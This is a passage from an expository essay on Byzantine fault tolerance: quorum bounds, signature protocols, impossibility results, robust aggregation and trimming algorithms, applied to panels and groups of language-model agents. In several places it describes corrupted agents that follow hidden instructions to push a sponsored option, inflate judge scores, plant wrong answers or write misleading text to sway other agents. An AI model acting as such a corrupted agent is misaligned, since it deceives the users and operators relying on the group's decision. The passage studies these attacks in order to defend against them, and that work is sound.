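Later algorithms need far less communication. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong gave methods whose communication grows only as a power of the group's size, and proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds. *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Early Stopping, Optimal Resilience and Polynomial Complexity* (2015) reports that combining the fewest members, the fewest rounds and messages of reasonable size in one protocol proved "surprisingly challenging". Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine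 Agreement Problems are Expensive*, prove that any agreement problem takes at least on the order of f² messages in the worst case, unless members can solve it by deciding a fixed value without communicating.

### The same limit from quorums

Many practical protocols use a quorum of q votes instead of nested reports. An honest member votes only once on each decision, but a corrupted member may equivocate by voting for both sides.

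Suppose both "approve" and "reject" collect q votes. Two sets of q members in a group of n must have at least 2q − n members in common. If this overlap is larger than f, it includes an honest member, who would have had to vote twice. Contradictory decisions are therefore impossible if 2q − n > f, which is the same as

q > (n + f)/2

As with a trusted counter, the honest members must also be able to fill a quorum alone, in case the corrupted ones refuse to vote:

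q ≤ n − f

Both conditions can hold only if (n + f)/2 < n − f, which simplifies to n > 3f.

| Members n | Corrupted f | q must exceed | q can be at most | Quorums that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 61 to 80 |
| 100 | 33 | 66.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 100 | 34 | 67 | 66 | none |

The second condition matters because the members can't always wait for missing votes. If every message arrives by a known deadline, a member whose vote is missing must be faulty. Without a deadline, an honest member with a slow connection looks the same as a corrupted one refusing to vote, and a group that waits for votes from more than n − f members may wait forever. Designers often assume *partial synchrony*, a model studied by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984), in which messages may take arbitrarily long until some unknown moment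 and arrive promptly afterwards.

The two derivations reach one third from different assumptions. The ring argument assumes unsigned messages and applies even if every message arrives on time. The quorum argument assumes unpredictable delays, and Decentralized Thoughts confirms that the limit under partial synchrony holds even if the members have a trusted system of signing keys. A designer who wants to tolerate Byzantine faults in a third or more of the members therefore needs both signatures and reliable deadlines.

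### Stalled, contradictory and false decisions

The quorum determines what goes wrong past the threshold. As with a trusted counter, n − q + 1 corrupted members can stall a decision, and q can certify anything they like without honest votes. But when members exchange messages, 2q − n corrupted members can also produce two contradictory decisions. For a group of 100, these formulas give the following numbers.

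| Quorum q | Corrupted members needed to stall | Needed for contradictory decisions | Needed to certify anything alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 2 | 51 |
| 67 | 34 | 34 | 67 |
| 80 | 21 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

A bare majority was the best quorum when a trusted server counted the votes. Without the server, two corrupted members out of 100 can make that quorum fail. If 49 honest members vote to approve and 49 vote to reject, the two corrupted members can send approvals to some members and rejections to others, so that both sides appear to have 51 votes.

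With a two-thirds quorum of 67 members, stalling and contradiction both become possible when 34 members, about a third of the group, are corrupted. Stalling is much easier, because the attackers only have to stay silent. To produce contradictory decisions, they need the 66 honest members to split evenly, for example because a corrupted member sent different proposals to the two halves. Even then, the attackers can't certify a proposal that every honest member refuses unless they have 67 members, about two thirds of the group.

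Honest members' mistakes make it easier for a false decision to pass. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies members that follow the voting protocol but endorse an invalid action. If e honest members make the same mistake, the action passes once f + e reaches q. The quorum rule then ensures only that nobody records the opposite decision.

### Crashes and mixed faults

The limit rises if members can crash but never lie. Such members don't cast conflicting votes, so any two quorums need only one member in common, faulty or not. This requires 2q > n instead of 2q − n > f. Together with q ≤ n − f, it gives n > 2f, so under partial synchrony the threshold for crash faults is one half. A group of 100 with a quorum of 51 can lose 49 members and still decide. Pease and colleagues showed that with reliable deadlines, agreement is possible however many processors are faulty, as long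 as the faulty ones can withhold information but not falsify it.

Real groups may contain several kinds of faulty member at once. He and Yu describe Basilic, a family of protocols that distinguishes t Byzantine members from d *deceitful* ones, which mainly threaten agreement, and b *benign* ones, which mainly threaten termination. Basilic reaches consensus if

n > 3t + d + 2b

and no protocol can do better under the same assumptions.

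The quorum argument helps explain this formula. Suppose deceitful members always vote but may vote for both sides, while benign members may stay silent but never vote twice. Then only t + d members can vote twice, so agreement needs 2q − n > t + d. Only t + b members can stay silent, so termination needs q ≤ n − t − b. Combining these inequalities gives Basilic's condition, which becomes n > 3t with only Byzantine faults and n > 2b with only benign ones.

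A group of 100 could tolerate 10 Byzantine, 30 deceitful and 19 benign members, since 30 + 30 + 38 = 98. That is 59% of the group, far more than a third, but the guarantee holds only if the faults are of the assumed kinds. If an attacker can also make the "deceitful" members fall silent, they are Byzantine, and the group is far past its limit. For blockchains that need only *eventual* consensus, He and Yu also report a weaker condition, n > 2t + d + q in the original notation (where q means benign members, not a quorum).

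### Signatures and deadlines

Claims about "authenticated" messages are easy to misread because the word has two meanings. With an *authenticated channel*, the receiver knows who sent a message but cannot prove to anyone else what it said, as with a phone call from a familiar voice. With a *transferable signature*, the receiver can pass the message on and any third party can check the signature, as with a signed letter.

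Authenticated channels don't raise the one-third limit, because the limit already assumes them. *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) assumes authenticated channels and on-time delivery throughout. Without further setup, a sender can reliably broadcast a value to the group only if fewer than a third of the members are corrupted. With a *public-key infrastructure*, which gives all members the keys they need to check one another's signatures, broadcast is possible for any number of corrupted members f below the group size n. Anand and Pappas state the one-third theorem for "authenticated" channels, meaning channels that identify the sender to the receiver, while Dolev and Strong use "authentication" to mean signatures that other members can also check.

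Signatures allow three generals to cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. When the lieutenants exchange these orders, both see conflicting orders that only the commander could have signed, so they know he is the traitor. Both then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating if the orders conflict. A traitorous lieutenant can't invent a conflicting order, because he can't forge the commander's signature.

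Larger groups also have to handle messages that arrive at the last moment. A second post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) illustrates this with a simple protocol that fails. The leader sends a signed value in round one, and everyone forwards it in round two. Members who have seen exactly one value output it, and the rest output a default. A corrupted leader can send nothing in round one and send a signed value to a single honest member in round two. That member outputs the value but has no time left to forward it to the others, who output the default.

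The *Dolev–Strong protocol* solves this by requiring more signatures each round. In round k, a member accepts a value only if it carries signatures from k different members, starting with the leader. If a round remains, the member adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone. After f + 1 rounds, a member that has accepted exactly one value outputs it, and any other member outputs the default. Each member forwards at most two values, since two are enough to show that the leader is corrupted.

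If an honest member accepts a value before the last round, it forwards the value in time for everyone else to accept it. If it accepts a value in the last round, the value carries f + 1 signatures, at most f of them from corrupted members, so at least one honest member signed the value earlier and has already sent it to everyone. Either way, no honest member can output a value that the others have missed. If the leader is honest, only one value carries its signature, so everyone outputs that value.

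This proof never compares f with a third or a half of the group. If 98 out of 100 members are corrupted, the remaining two still agree on what the leader sent, although it takes 99 rounds. (Lamport and colleagues had published a very similar protocol, but Decentralized Thoughts points out that they don't seem to state explicitly that members must refuse a chain of k signatures after round k.)

### Why consensus still needs an honest majority

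Broadcast only distributes one member's value, which may be false. In consensus, every member starts with a value, and the usual validity condition requires that if all honest members start with the same value, they decide on it. Civit and colleagues prove that consensus with this condition requires n > 2f, even with signatures.

Suppose five out of ten members start with 0 and five with 1, and the protocol is meant to tolerate five corrupted members. If the second five are corrupted but behave like honest members that started with 1, validity requires the first five to decide 0. If the first five are the corrupted ones and behave like honest members that started with 0, the second five must decide 1. If all ten are honest, each group sees the same messages as when the other group was corrupted, so the first five decide 0 and the second five decide 1, which violates agreement. Signatures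 don't help, because nobody has forged anything or sent conflicting messages.

If fewer than half of the members are corrupted, they can reach consensus by running Dolev–Strong once for each member's value. The honest members all end up with the same list and pick the most frequent value. If they all started with the same value, it fills more than half of the list and is chosen. The protocol replaces the trusted server, so the threshold is again one half, as it was when the server counted the votes.

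An honest majority also matters to outsiders who rely on the group's records. A member running Dolev–Strong must know when a chain of signatures arrived, but it can't later prove the arrival time to a client that was offline. So, according to Decentralized Thoughts, the protocol doesn't work for passive clients if half or more of the servers are corrupted. Roughgarden notes that many applications of replicated systems are useful only if a strict majority is honest, even though Dolev–Strong works for any number of corrupted members.

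### When messages have no deadline

In an *asynchronous* network, messages can take any length of time to arrive. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that every deterministic consensus protocol for such a network may fail to terminate if even one member can crash, regardless of the group's size.

The first step of the proof finds a starting position from which both outcomes are still possible. Suppose four members must decide 0 if they all start with 0, and 1 if they all start with 1. Changing one input at a time takes them from 0000 through 0001, 0011 and 0111 to 1111. If the inputs alone determined the outcome, it would switch from 0 to 1 somewhere in this sequence, between two positions that differ in only one member's input. But if that member crashes before it sends anything, the others can't tell the two positions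 apart and must decide the same value in both. So the outcome must sometimes depend on which messages arrive and when.

The second step shows that delays can keep the outcome open forever. If the group were about to decide, the outcome would depend on what one particular member received next. Suppose this member goes silent. The others can't wait for it, because it may have crashed, and they can't decide without it, because it may be alive and already committed to the other outcome. Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a lecture on the proof, adds that the theorem only rules out coping with all single failures, so an algorithm may still cope with some.

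Loui and Abu-Amara proved the same result for processes that communicate through shared memory, as Gafni and Losa (2023) recount in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*. The result affects only the guarantee of reaching a decision, since a protocol can preserve agreement and validity by never deciding. Designers get around it by letting members make random choices, which can make an endless run vanishingly unlikely, or by assuming partial synchrony and accepting that the group may stall until messages arrive on time again.

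A designer may not know in advance whether messages will meet their deadlines. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) shows when one protocol can tolerate s corrupted members if messages arrive on time and a smaller number, a, if they don't. For s between a third and a half of the group's n members, this is possible exactly when a + 2s < n. A group of 100 that tolerates 40 corrupted members when messages are on time can therefore tolerate at most 19 when they are late, and one that tolerates 49 when they are on time can tolerate only one when they are late. Raising the threshold towards one half thus leaves the group more vulnerable to late messages, which an attacker may be able to cause.

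### When honest members start with different values

The usual validity condition applies only if all honest members start with the same value. If even one honest member starts with a different value, the condition permits any decision, including a value that only corrupted members proposed. The *weak validity* that Civit and colleagues describe requires even less, because it applies only if no member is corrupted and everyone proposes the same value.

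The usual condition is that if all honest members start with the same value, they must decide that value. With two possible values, this means the decision must match at least one honest member's input, according to lecture material from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. If the group decides 1, some honest member must have started with 1, since otherwise all honest members would have started with 0 and decided 0. This reasoning doesn't work with three or more values.

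*Strong consensus* requires the decision to be an honest member's input however many values there are. (Some authors use the name for the usual condition.) Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, showed that it takes more honest members as the number of possible values grows. With m possible values and unsigned messages, the condition is

n > max(3, m) · f

The University of Illinois' *Homework 1 Solution Sketch* gives a short proof. Suppose n = mf, all members are honest, and exactly f of them start with each value. A member that starts with 0 cannot rule out that all f members with value 1 are corrupted. If they are, no honest member started with 1, so the member must not decide 1. The same applies to every value except its own. Each member can therefore safely decide only its own value, and the group never agrees. The 3 in the condition comes from the general limit for unsigned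 messages.

If the condition holds, the members can broadcast their inputs with an algorithm such as OM(f), so that everyone has the same list, and then choose the most frequent value. Since n > mf, that value appears more than f times. The corrupted members account for only f entries, so at least one honest member must have sent it.

Suppose seven agents, two of them corrupted, must choose between paying an invoice, rejecting it, holding it and referring it to a manager. Two honest agents vote to pay, two to reject and one to hold, while both corrupted agents vote to refer it. Three options tie with two votes each, and the tie-breaking rule may pick the referral, which no honest agent proposed. Seven agents are enough for ordinary consensus with two corrupted, but strong consensus, which requires the result to be an option some honest agent proposed, needs nine agents with four options and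 21 with ten. Anand and Pappas let their agents choose any integer from 0 to 50, so strong consensus with two corrupted agents would need a group of at least 103.

Signatures can't remove the dependence on m, because no member in the Illinois argument forges a message or contradicts itself. The same solution sketch shows that n > mf is necessary even on a network that delivers every message identically to everyone. Agents that answer in free text have practically unlimited options, so a group of ordinary size can't guarantee strong consensus with even one corrupted member.

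Designers can avoid this problem by changing what they require of the decision. Civit and colleagues describe blockchain systems in which the chosen value must pass a test that anyone can perform, such as checking that the client who issued a transaction signed it correctly. A corrupted member's proposal can still win if it passes. When the values are numbers, a group can instead require the result to lie between the lowest and highest honest inputs, and the number of members needed for this doesn't increase with the number of possible values.

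## What changes when the answer is a number or members hear only their neighbours?

When a group estimates a quantity, what matters is how far the corrupted members can move the result.

Suppose five honest agents estimate the cost of a repair at 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 dollars, and two corrupted agents both report 1,000. The mean is 2,105/7, or about 301. The median, the fourth of the seven values in order, is 22. If the corrupted agents report a million instead, the mean rises to nearly 286,000 but the median is still 22.

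The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest fraction of the values that an adversary must replace to move the result as far as it likes. Staying below this failure threshold guarantees only that the error has some limit.

| Rule for seven values | Result with two reports of 1,000 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 300.7 | 1/7 |
| Mean without the lowest and highest value | 217.4 | 2/7 |
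| Mean without the two lowest and two highest | 22.3 | 3/7 |
| Median | 22 | 4/7 |

Removing extreme values works only if the designer removes enough of them, which requires a good guess about f. The median needs no such guess because it stays between the lowest and highest honest values whenever f < n/2. If it were higher than every honest value, at least half of all the values would be too, and those would all have to come from corrupted members, who make up less than half of the group.

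Corrupted members can still move the median within the honest range. The median of the five honest estimates is 21, and two corrupted agents can move it to any value from 20 to 22 by reporting that value themselves. Four corrupted agents among nine can raise it to 24, the highest honest estimate. In a large group, corrupted members who all report high values move the median up to the value that exceeds a share 1/(2(1 − ρ)) of the honest estimates. That share is 62.5% when ρ is 20%, 75% when ρ is one third, and 91% when ρ is 45%. This shift does little harm if the honest estimates are close together, but a lot if they range from 5 to 500.

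### Panels that average their scores

Developers often use panels of language models to grade other models' answers. In PoLL, a design Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024, the panel reports the mean of its judges' scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses what happens to this mean when judges sometimes fail.

In their fault model, which comes from the statistician Peter Huber, judge i fails on any given answer with probability αᵢ, so the number of corrupted members is not fixed. A judge's score is right on average unless the judge fails, in which case the score can come from any distribution. This covers an attacker, a judge that flatters every answer, and software that records a zero when it can't read a judge's reply.

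If the true score is y and judge i's failed scores average μᵢ, the mean of N judges is off by

(1/N) · Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

on average. Suppose the true score is 3 and one of three judges fails on 10% of answers. If its failed scores average 303, the panel's expected score is 10 points too high. Ten times as many judges would not prevent this, because failed scores averaging 3,003 would have the same effect. For any positive failure rate and any panel size, some distribution of failed scores makes the bias as large as the attacker wants.

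The proof depends on scores far outside the scale. If the software rejects or clips anything outside 0 to 4, the bias in this example can't exceed 0.1 points. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the parser keeps scores within the scale, so the "unbounded" bias applies to a panel without a range check. The remaining bias is small here, but adding more judges with the same failure rate would not remove it.

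The proposed remedy, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single score, this is the ordinary median. When judges grade several attributes, the geometric median treats each judge's scores as one point. Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 on each of two attributes and a faulty judge gives it 0 and 5. Both scores are within the allowed range, but the pair is far from the other judges' scores, so it gets little weight. The algorithm finds the geometric median by starting from the mean and repeatedly recomputing a weighted average, in which each judge's weight is one divided by the distance between their scores and the current result.

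Acharya and colleagues tested this on three sets of graded answers. They used 13 open-weight models of 4 to 675 billion parameters as judges and replaced a chosen share of the scores with bad ones. Each panel had three judges because their scores were so strongly correlated that a fourth added little.

The geometric median's largest gain over the mean came under an attack that used extreme scores, nearly all of them off the scale. With 40% of scores replaced on a benchmark scored from 0 to 4, the root-mean-square error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, so neither result was usable. At that rate, at least two of the three judges' scores are replaced on about 35% of answers, and no median can tolerate a corrupted majority. A range check would have caught most of the extreme scores.

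A more informative attack set each attribute at random to the lowest or highest mark. With 30% of scores replaced, one panel's error was 1.18 with the geometric median, 19% lower than the error of about 1.45 with the mean. When the bad scores were all zeros or the reverse of the true scores, the two rules differed by at most 0.3 points. Taking a separate median for each attribute worked about as well as the geometric median against every attack except the random extremes.

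With no injected errors, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by about 1%. This seems a reasonable price for protection against an attack. Without one, the benefit is probably small for most panels, since unreadable replies made up only 0.6% of the total on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. (The smallest judge was an exception, and failed on 33% of answers in the second.)

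### Agreeing on a number in rounds

A median works if all the numbers arrive in one trusted place. Otherwise, corrupted members can equivocate and leave honest members with different medians. The general methods for exact agreement solve this, but a group can use a simpler method if it needs only *approximate agreement*, where the honest members' final values lie within some small distance ε of each other.

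In each round, every member sends its current value to all the others. It then applies a *trimming filter*, which discards the f highest and f lowest values on its list, and averages the rest to get its new value. Anand and Pappas, who also put this filter in front of language models, trace it to 1986 work by Dolev and colleagues.

Suppose three honest members hold the values 0, 6 and 12, and a fourth member is corrupted. The corrupted member sends −100 to the first member, 6 to the second and 100 to the third.

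| Honest member | Values on its list | After trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −100, 0, 6, 12 | 0, 6 | 3 |
| Second | 0, 6, 6, 12 | 6, 6 | 6 |
| Third | 0, 6, 12, 100 | 6, 12 | 9 |

The range of the honest agents' values has shrunk from 12 to 6. If the attack continues, the range halves again in every round and is below 0.1 after seven rounds.

The filter works for two reasons. First, any value that survives it lies within the honest range, since at most f corrupted values can lie above that range and at most f below. Second, the lists of two honest members differ in at most f places, because honest members send everyone the same value. Each member averages n − 2f values after trimming, so the new values of two honest members can differ by at most

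f/(n − 2f)

times the old honest range. This factor is less than one exactly when n > 3f. With 20 corrupted members out of 100 it is one third, and five rounds reduce the range to less than 1% of its original size. With 33 it is 33/34, and the same reduction may take up to 155 rounds.

With n = 3f, the attacker can stop all progress. Suppose two honest members hold 0 and 12, and a corrupted member sends 0 to the first and 12 to the second. The first sees 0, 0 and 12, trims one value from each end and keeps 0. The second sees 0, 12 and 12 and keeps 12. The ring argument of Fischer, Lynch and Merritt shows that no other algorithm using unsigned messages can do better. But if members can't send different values to different members, everyone sees the same list and reaches the same value in a single round whenever n ≥ 2f + 1.

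Approximate agreement is possible even when messages have no deadline and one member may crash, conditions under which deterministic protocols can't guarantee exact agreement. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, note that the early work on trimming included networks with and without message deadlines.

### Several numbers at once

Groups often have to agree on a list of numbers, such as a position on a map or scores on several criteria. Taking the median of each number separately keeps each one within the range of honest members' values, but the combination may make no sense. Suppose a group of three members, all honest, divides a budget of 100 between three projects, and each member gives everything to a different project. The median for every project is 0, so the group spends nothing.

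A stricter condition requires the result to be a weighted average of the honest members' lists, which in geometric terms means that it lies in their *convex hull*. Any such average of the three budgets would still add up to 100. In 2013, Vaidya and Garg, and separately Mendes and Herlihy, worked out how many members this takes when each list has d numbers. With unsigned messages and reliable deadlines, a group needs

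n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

Without deadlines, it needs n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1 even for approximate agreement.

A triangle shows why the threshold depends on the dimension. Suppose members A, B and C hold its corners and one of them may be corrupted. If B is corrupted, the result must lie on the side between A and C, and if C is corrupted, on the side between A and B. A cannot rule out either case, so it must choose the only point on both sides, which is its own corner. The same reasoning keeps B and C at their own corners, so the three never agree, even if all of them are honest and every message reaches everyone unchanged. In d dimensions the same argument uses a shape with d + 1 corners and f members at each.

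Tolerating one corrupted member therefore takes a group of at least four when d = 2 and seven when d = 5. Text *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, often have hundreds of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the group needs at least 770 members.

The geometric median avoids this requirement by guaranteeing less. Its breakdown point is about one half in any dimension, but its result can lie outside the honest convex hull. Suppose six evaluators score an answer on two criteria. Of the four honest evaluators, two give it (8, 10) and two give it (12, 10). The two corrupted evaluators give it (10, 20). The geometric median is 10 on the first criterion and about 11.2 on the second, although every honest evaluator gave the second a 10.

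A lemma that Acharya and colleagues use limits this drift. If a share ρ of the points is corrupted and all the others lie within distance r of the truth, the geometric median is at most

r · (1 − ρ)/√(1 − 2ρ)

away from the truth. The multiplier is 1.15 when ρ is one third, 1.74 when it is 45% and 3.6 when it is 49%. Near one half, the guarantee is therefore weak unless honest members almost agree already. For text embeddings, even a small distance may separate an instruction to pay an invoice from an instruction to reject it, and the geometric median usually isn't the embedding of any member's answer.

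Jo uses the geometric median in DecentLLMs, a system in which several worker agents answer a question and a separate group of evaluators scores the answers. The system aggregates scores rather than embeddings, so d is only five, with one score from 0 to 20 for each of five criteria. The evaluators first exchange scores through a broadcast protocol that gives every honest evaluator the same list, even if a corrupted evaluator sends different scores to different peers. Each evaluator then computes the geometric median of the scores for every answer, and the answer with the highest result wins. Because the broadcast handles equivocation, the geometric median is needed only to limit the effect of false scores.

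On 100 multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs scored 71. Systems that vote on one leader's answer scored 64 with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a majority quorum. Jo simulated these two systems by assuming that the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, an assumption that favours DecentLLMs.

For a single question, Jo also added corrupted evaluators to eight honest ones. The corrupted evaluators gave full marks to a planted wrong answer and zero to the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six of them, but chose the planted answer with seven. Seven of 15 evaluators is 47%, still below the breakdown point. Below that point, corrupted evaluators can move a score only so far, but that can be enough to change which answer ranks first.

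The geometry suggests how a minority could win here. The geometric median is the point where equally strong pulls towards every score balance. If seven corrupted evaluators report identical scores, the result stays there unless the eight honest pulls add up to more than seven. When each evaluator gives one score, the honest pulls all point the same way and add up to eight. When each gives five, the honest pulls point in slightly different directions. If each is about 29 degrees off their common direction, their sum falls to seven and the corrupted evaluators decide the result. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* similarly calls the method "brittle under high-variance scoring".

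A simpler rule, choosing the answer with the highest median total score, might have withstood this attack. In Jo's table of total scores, every honest evaluator gave the winning answer at least 66 points out of 100 and the planted answer at most 39. With eight honest evaluators out of 15, each answer's median stays within the range of scores the honest evaluators gave it, so the planted answer could not have overtaken the winning one.

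### Members who hear only their neighbours

So far every member could send messages directly to every other. In a sparse network, some messages have to pass through other members, who may change them. The *connectivity* κ of a network is the smallest number of members whose removal cuts it into separate parts (or n − 1 if everyone is linked to everyone). Danny Dolev showed in 1982 that agreement by unsigned messages is possible if and only if

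n ≥ 3f + 1 and κ ≥ 2f + 1

If the network's connectivity κ is at least 2f + 1, any two members can reach each other by 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediate members. The sender uses all of these routes and the receiver believes the majority, which is correct because f corrupted members can spoil at most f routes. If κ is only 2f, some set of 2f members carries every message between two parts of the network. If half of these members report one thing and half report another, the receiver can't tell which half is lying. A ring of 100 members has a connectivity of two, so it can't tolerate even one corrupted member.

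Relaying messages in this way requires members to know the routes through the network. LeBlanc and colleagues study a method that needs only the values of direct neighbours. In each round, a member does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
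3. It averages the remaining values with its own to get its new value.

F is the number of corrupted members the designer wants to tolerate. Unlike the filter for complete networks, this *local trimming algorithm* never discards the member's own value. If at most F members are corrupted, honest members' values stay within the range of their initial values, whatever the network looks like. Plain averaging doesn't guarantee this, because a single member that refuses to change its value can pull everyone else to it.

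Whether honest members also agree depends on the network, and high connectivity isn't enough. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two clusters of four. Each member has links to the three others in its cluster and to two members of the other cluster. Suppose F = 2, everyone in the first cluster holds 10 and everyone in the second holds 20. A member of the first cluster hears 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20. It discards both 20s, the only values it hears from the other cluster, and stays at 10. A member of the second cluster likewise discards both 10s and stays at 20, so the clusters never agree even though no member is corrupted.

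This network has a connectivity of five, so it satisfies Dolev's condition for two corrupted members. The group could reach agreement by relaying messages even if two members were Byzantine, but the trimming algorithm fails when none are. LeBlanc and colleagues show that trimming can fail in the same way in larger networks. With F = 10, it does not ensure agreement in one network of 100 members that has a connectivity of 59.

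The algorithm needs some member to have more links outside its own cluster than trimming can remove. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) introduced a measure of this. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups that share no members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network of two clusters is not 3-robust, because nobody in either cluster has more than two neighbours outside it.

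Even 3-robustness may not be enough against two corrupted members, since an attacker can corrupt the members that link the clusters. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if, for any two such groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside its group, or at least s members across the two groups do. With s = F + 1, at least one of those members is honest.

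The conditions for agreement depend on whether corrupted members can equivocate and on whether F limits their number in the whole network (a *total* bound) or only among each honest member's neighbours (a *local* bound).

| What corrupted members can do | Bound F | Condition for agreement by local trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Send false values, but the same to all neighbours | Total | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, necessary and sufficient |
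| Send false values, but the same to all neighbours | Local | (F + 1)-robust is necessary, (2F + 1)-robust is sufficient |
| Equivocate | Total or local | The honest members' own network is (F + 1)-robust, necessary and sufficient |

The condition in the last row must hold wherever the corrupted members are. A designer can ensure this by making the whole network (2F + 1)-robust.

These conditions give the familiar thresholds in a complete network, where every member is linked to every other. Such a network of n members is r-robust for every r up to n/2, rounded up. If members can equivocate, the n − F honest members must form an (F + 1)-robust network, which requires n ≥ 3F + 1. If they can't, the requirement is only n ≥ 2F + 1.

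In sparse networks, the corruption ratio alone doesn't determine whether the group can agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network in which an attacker can prevent agreement by corrupting members 5 and 6, while the group still agrees if members 1 and 4 are corrupted and everyone trims with F = 1. Members 1 and 4 share no honest neighbour, so each honest member has at most one corrupted neighbour. For the same reason, a large network with a local bound can tolerate far more than F corrupted members if they are spread out, but a few well-placed ones may prevent agreement.

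Robustness is also hard to check. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for arbitrary networks, and even their 14-member example has about 2.4 million pairs of groups to check. Building a robust network from the start is easier. An (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust when a new member joins and listens to at least r + s − 1 existing members. For instance, to tolerate two corrupted members that can't equivocate, a designer can start with five members all linked to each other and have each newcomer listen to any five existing members.

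## Can any rule survive a corrupted majority?

Plurality voting fails when half or more of the members are corrupted and all back the same wrong answer. *The Consensus Trap* proves that a large class of counting rules can't do better unless they give up protection against a corrupted minority.

The theorem covers label-only rules that treat all members and all answers alike. Treating members alike means that only the number of votes for each answer matters, and not who cast them. Treating answers alike means that if all the votes for A became votes for B and vice versa, the rule's chances of choosing A and B would swap as well. The rule may make random choices. All honest members give the correct answer, and all corrupted members give the same wrong one. For a group of n members, the theorem concerns two guarantees:

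- *Minority robustness* means that the rule chooses the correct answer with probability above 1/2 whenever fewer than n/2 members are corrupted.
- *Slight-majority robustness* means that it does so with probability at least 1/2 when the number of corrupted members is the smallest whole number above n/2.

No rule in this class has both properties. To prove this, let q be the smallest whole number greater than n/2, and suppose a rule has minority robustness.

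1. Suppose A is correct, q honest members answer A and the n − q corrupted members answer B. The corrupted members are a minority, so the rule chooses A with probability above 1/2.
2. Now swap the labels, so that q members answer B and n − q answer A. Since the rule treats answers alike, it chooses B with probability above 1/2.
3. Finally, suppose A is correct but q members are corrupted. They answer B, and the n − q honest members answer A. The vote counts are the same as in step 2, and the rule uses nothing else, so it again chooses B with probability above 1/2. It therefore chooses the correct answer with probability below 1/2 and lacks slight-majority robustness.

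In a group of five, a vote of three to two looks the same whether the three voters are honest or corrupted. A rule that always picked the less popular of two answers would survive three corrupted members but fail with one or two. The theorem requires only that a rule do as well as a coin toss against a slight corrupted majority. Cleverer counting or added randomness therefore can't help.

To tolerate a corrupted majority, a designer has to drop one of the assumptions. Quorum rules drop the equal treatment of answers. A high quorum can stop a corrupted majority from forcing a false approval, but it also makes genuine approvals easier to block. The other options are to read the members' reasoning, weight members unequally, or return more than one answer.

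### Reading the reasoning

*The Consensus Trap* describes a travel assistant that consults five agents about a hotel. Three of them have private instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel, and the other two notice that it has too few rooms for the group. A vote picks the sponsored hotel because only recommendations are counted, so the objection doesn't affect the result even though anyone could check it.

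In the paper's remedy, the agents write one answer together in *round-robin* order. The first agent writes up to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The next agent reads the question, its own private instructions and everything written so far, then continues the text. The turns repeat in a fixed order until the text reaches a final answer. An honest agent can correct a mistake before the answer is complete, and later agents will read the correction. The full method, RRMaj, produces five such texts separately and takes a plurality vote over their answers. This vote is still a label-only rule, but it counts texts instead of members, and honest agents can contribute to every text.

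Let V measure the error in the shared text. Let R be the least that an honest turn reduces V in expectation, and D the most that a corrupted turn increases it in expectation, over all the texts from which such turns may start. A full cycle of n turns contains (1 − ρ)n honest turns and ρn corrupted ones, so the expected change in V is at most

ρnD − (1 − ρ)nR

The text therefore improves in expectation if

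ρ < R/(R + D)

This limit is two thirds if an honest turn removes at least twice as much error as a corrupted turn can add. In a vote between two answers, an honest vote moves the tally one step towards the truth and a corrupted vote undoes one such step, so R = D and the limit is one half.

This condition is much weaker than the thresholds for Byzantine faults. It ensures only an average improvement, so the final answer may still be wrong, and it depends on D being small. A corrupted member that may write anything could write a convincing false derivation or instructions to the other agents, which could make D so large that the limit drops almost to zero. According to the paper, D may be small because language models tend to stay consistent with the text they are continuing, so a corrupted agent that reads a correct equation may build on it. A direct test of this effect was inconclusive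 and had complete results for only 17 questions.

The method also needs a trusted coordinator to run the schedule and pass on the text unchanged. Corrupted agents can't take extra turns, and they can't tell different agents different things because everyone reads the same text.

A separate experiment measured how the text changes from turn to turn, using 32 multiple-choice maths questions and groups with three corrupted agents out of five. After each turn, the researchers gave the question and the text to a copy of the model without the attacker's instruction, and compared its support for the correct answer with its support for the attacker's. Over complete cycles, an honest turn raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.352 on average, while a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. The two honest turns therefore outweighed the three corrupted ones, and a full cycle multiplied the odds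 by about 1.8. These are averages, whereas R and D are worst cases, and only 57% of cycles improved the text. When the copy also received the attacker's instruction, the average gain almost disappeared.

### How well the shared text works

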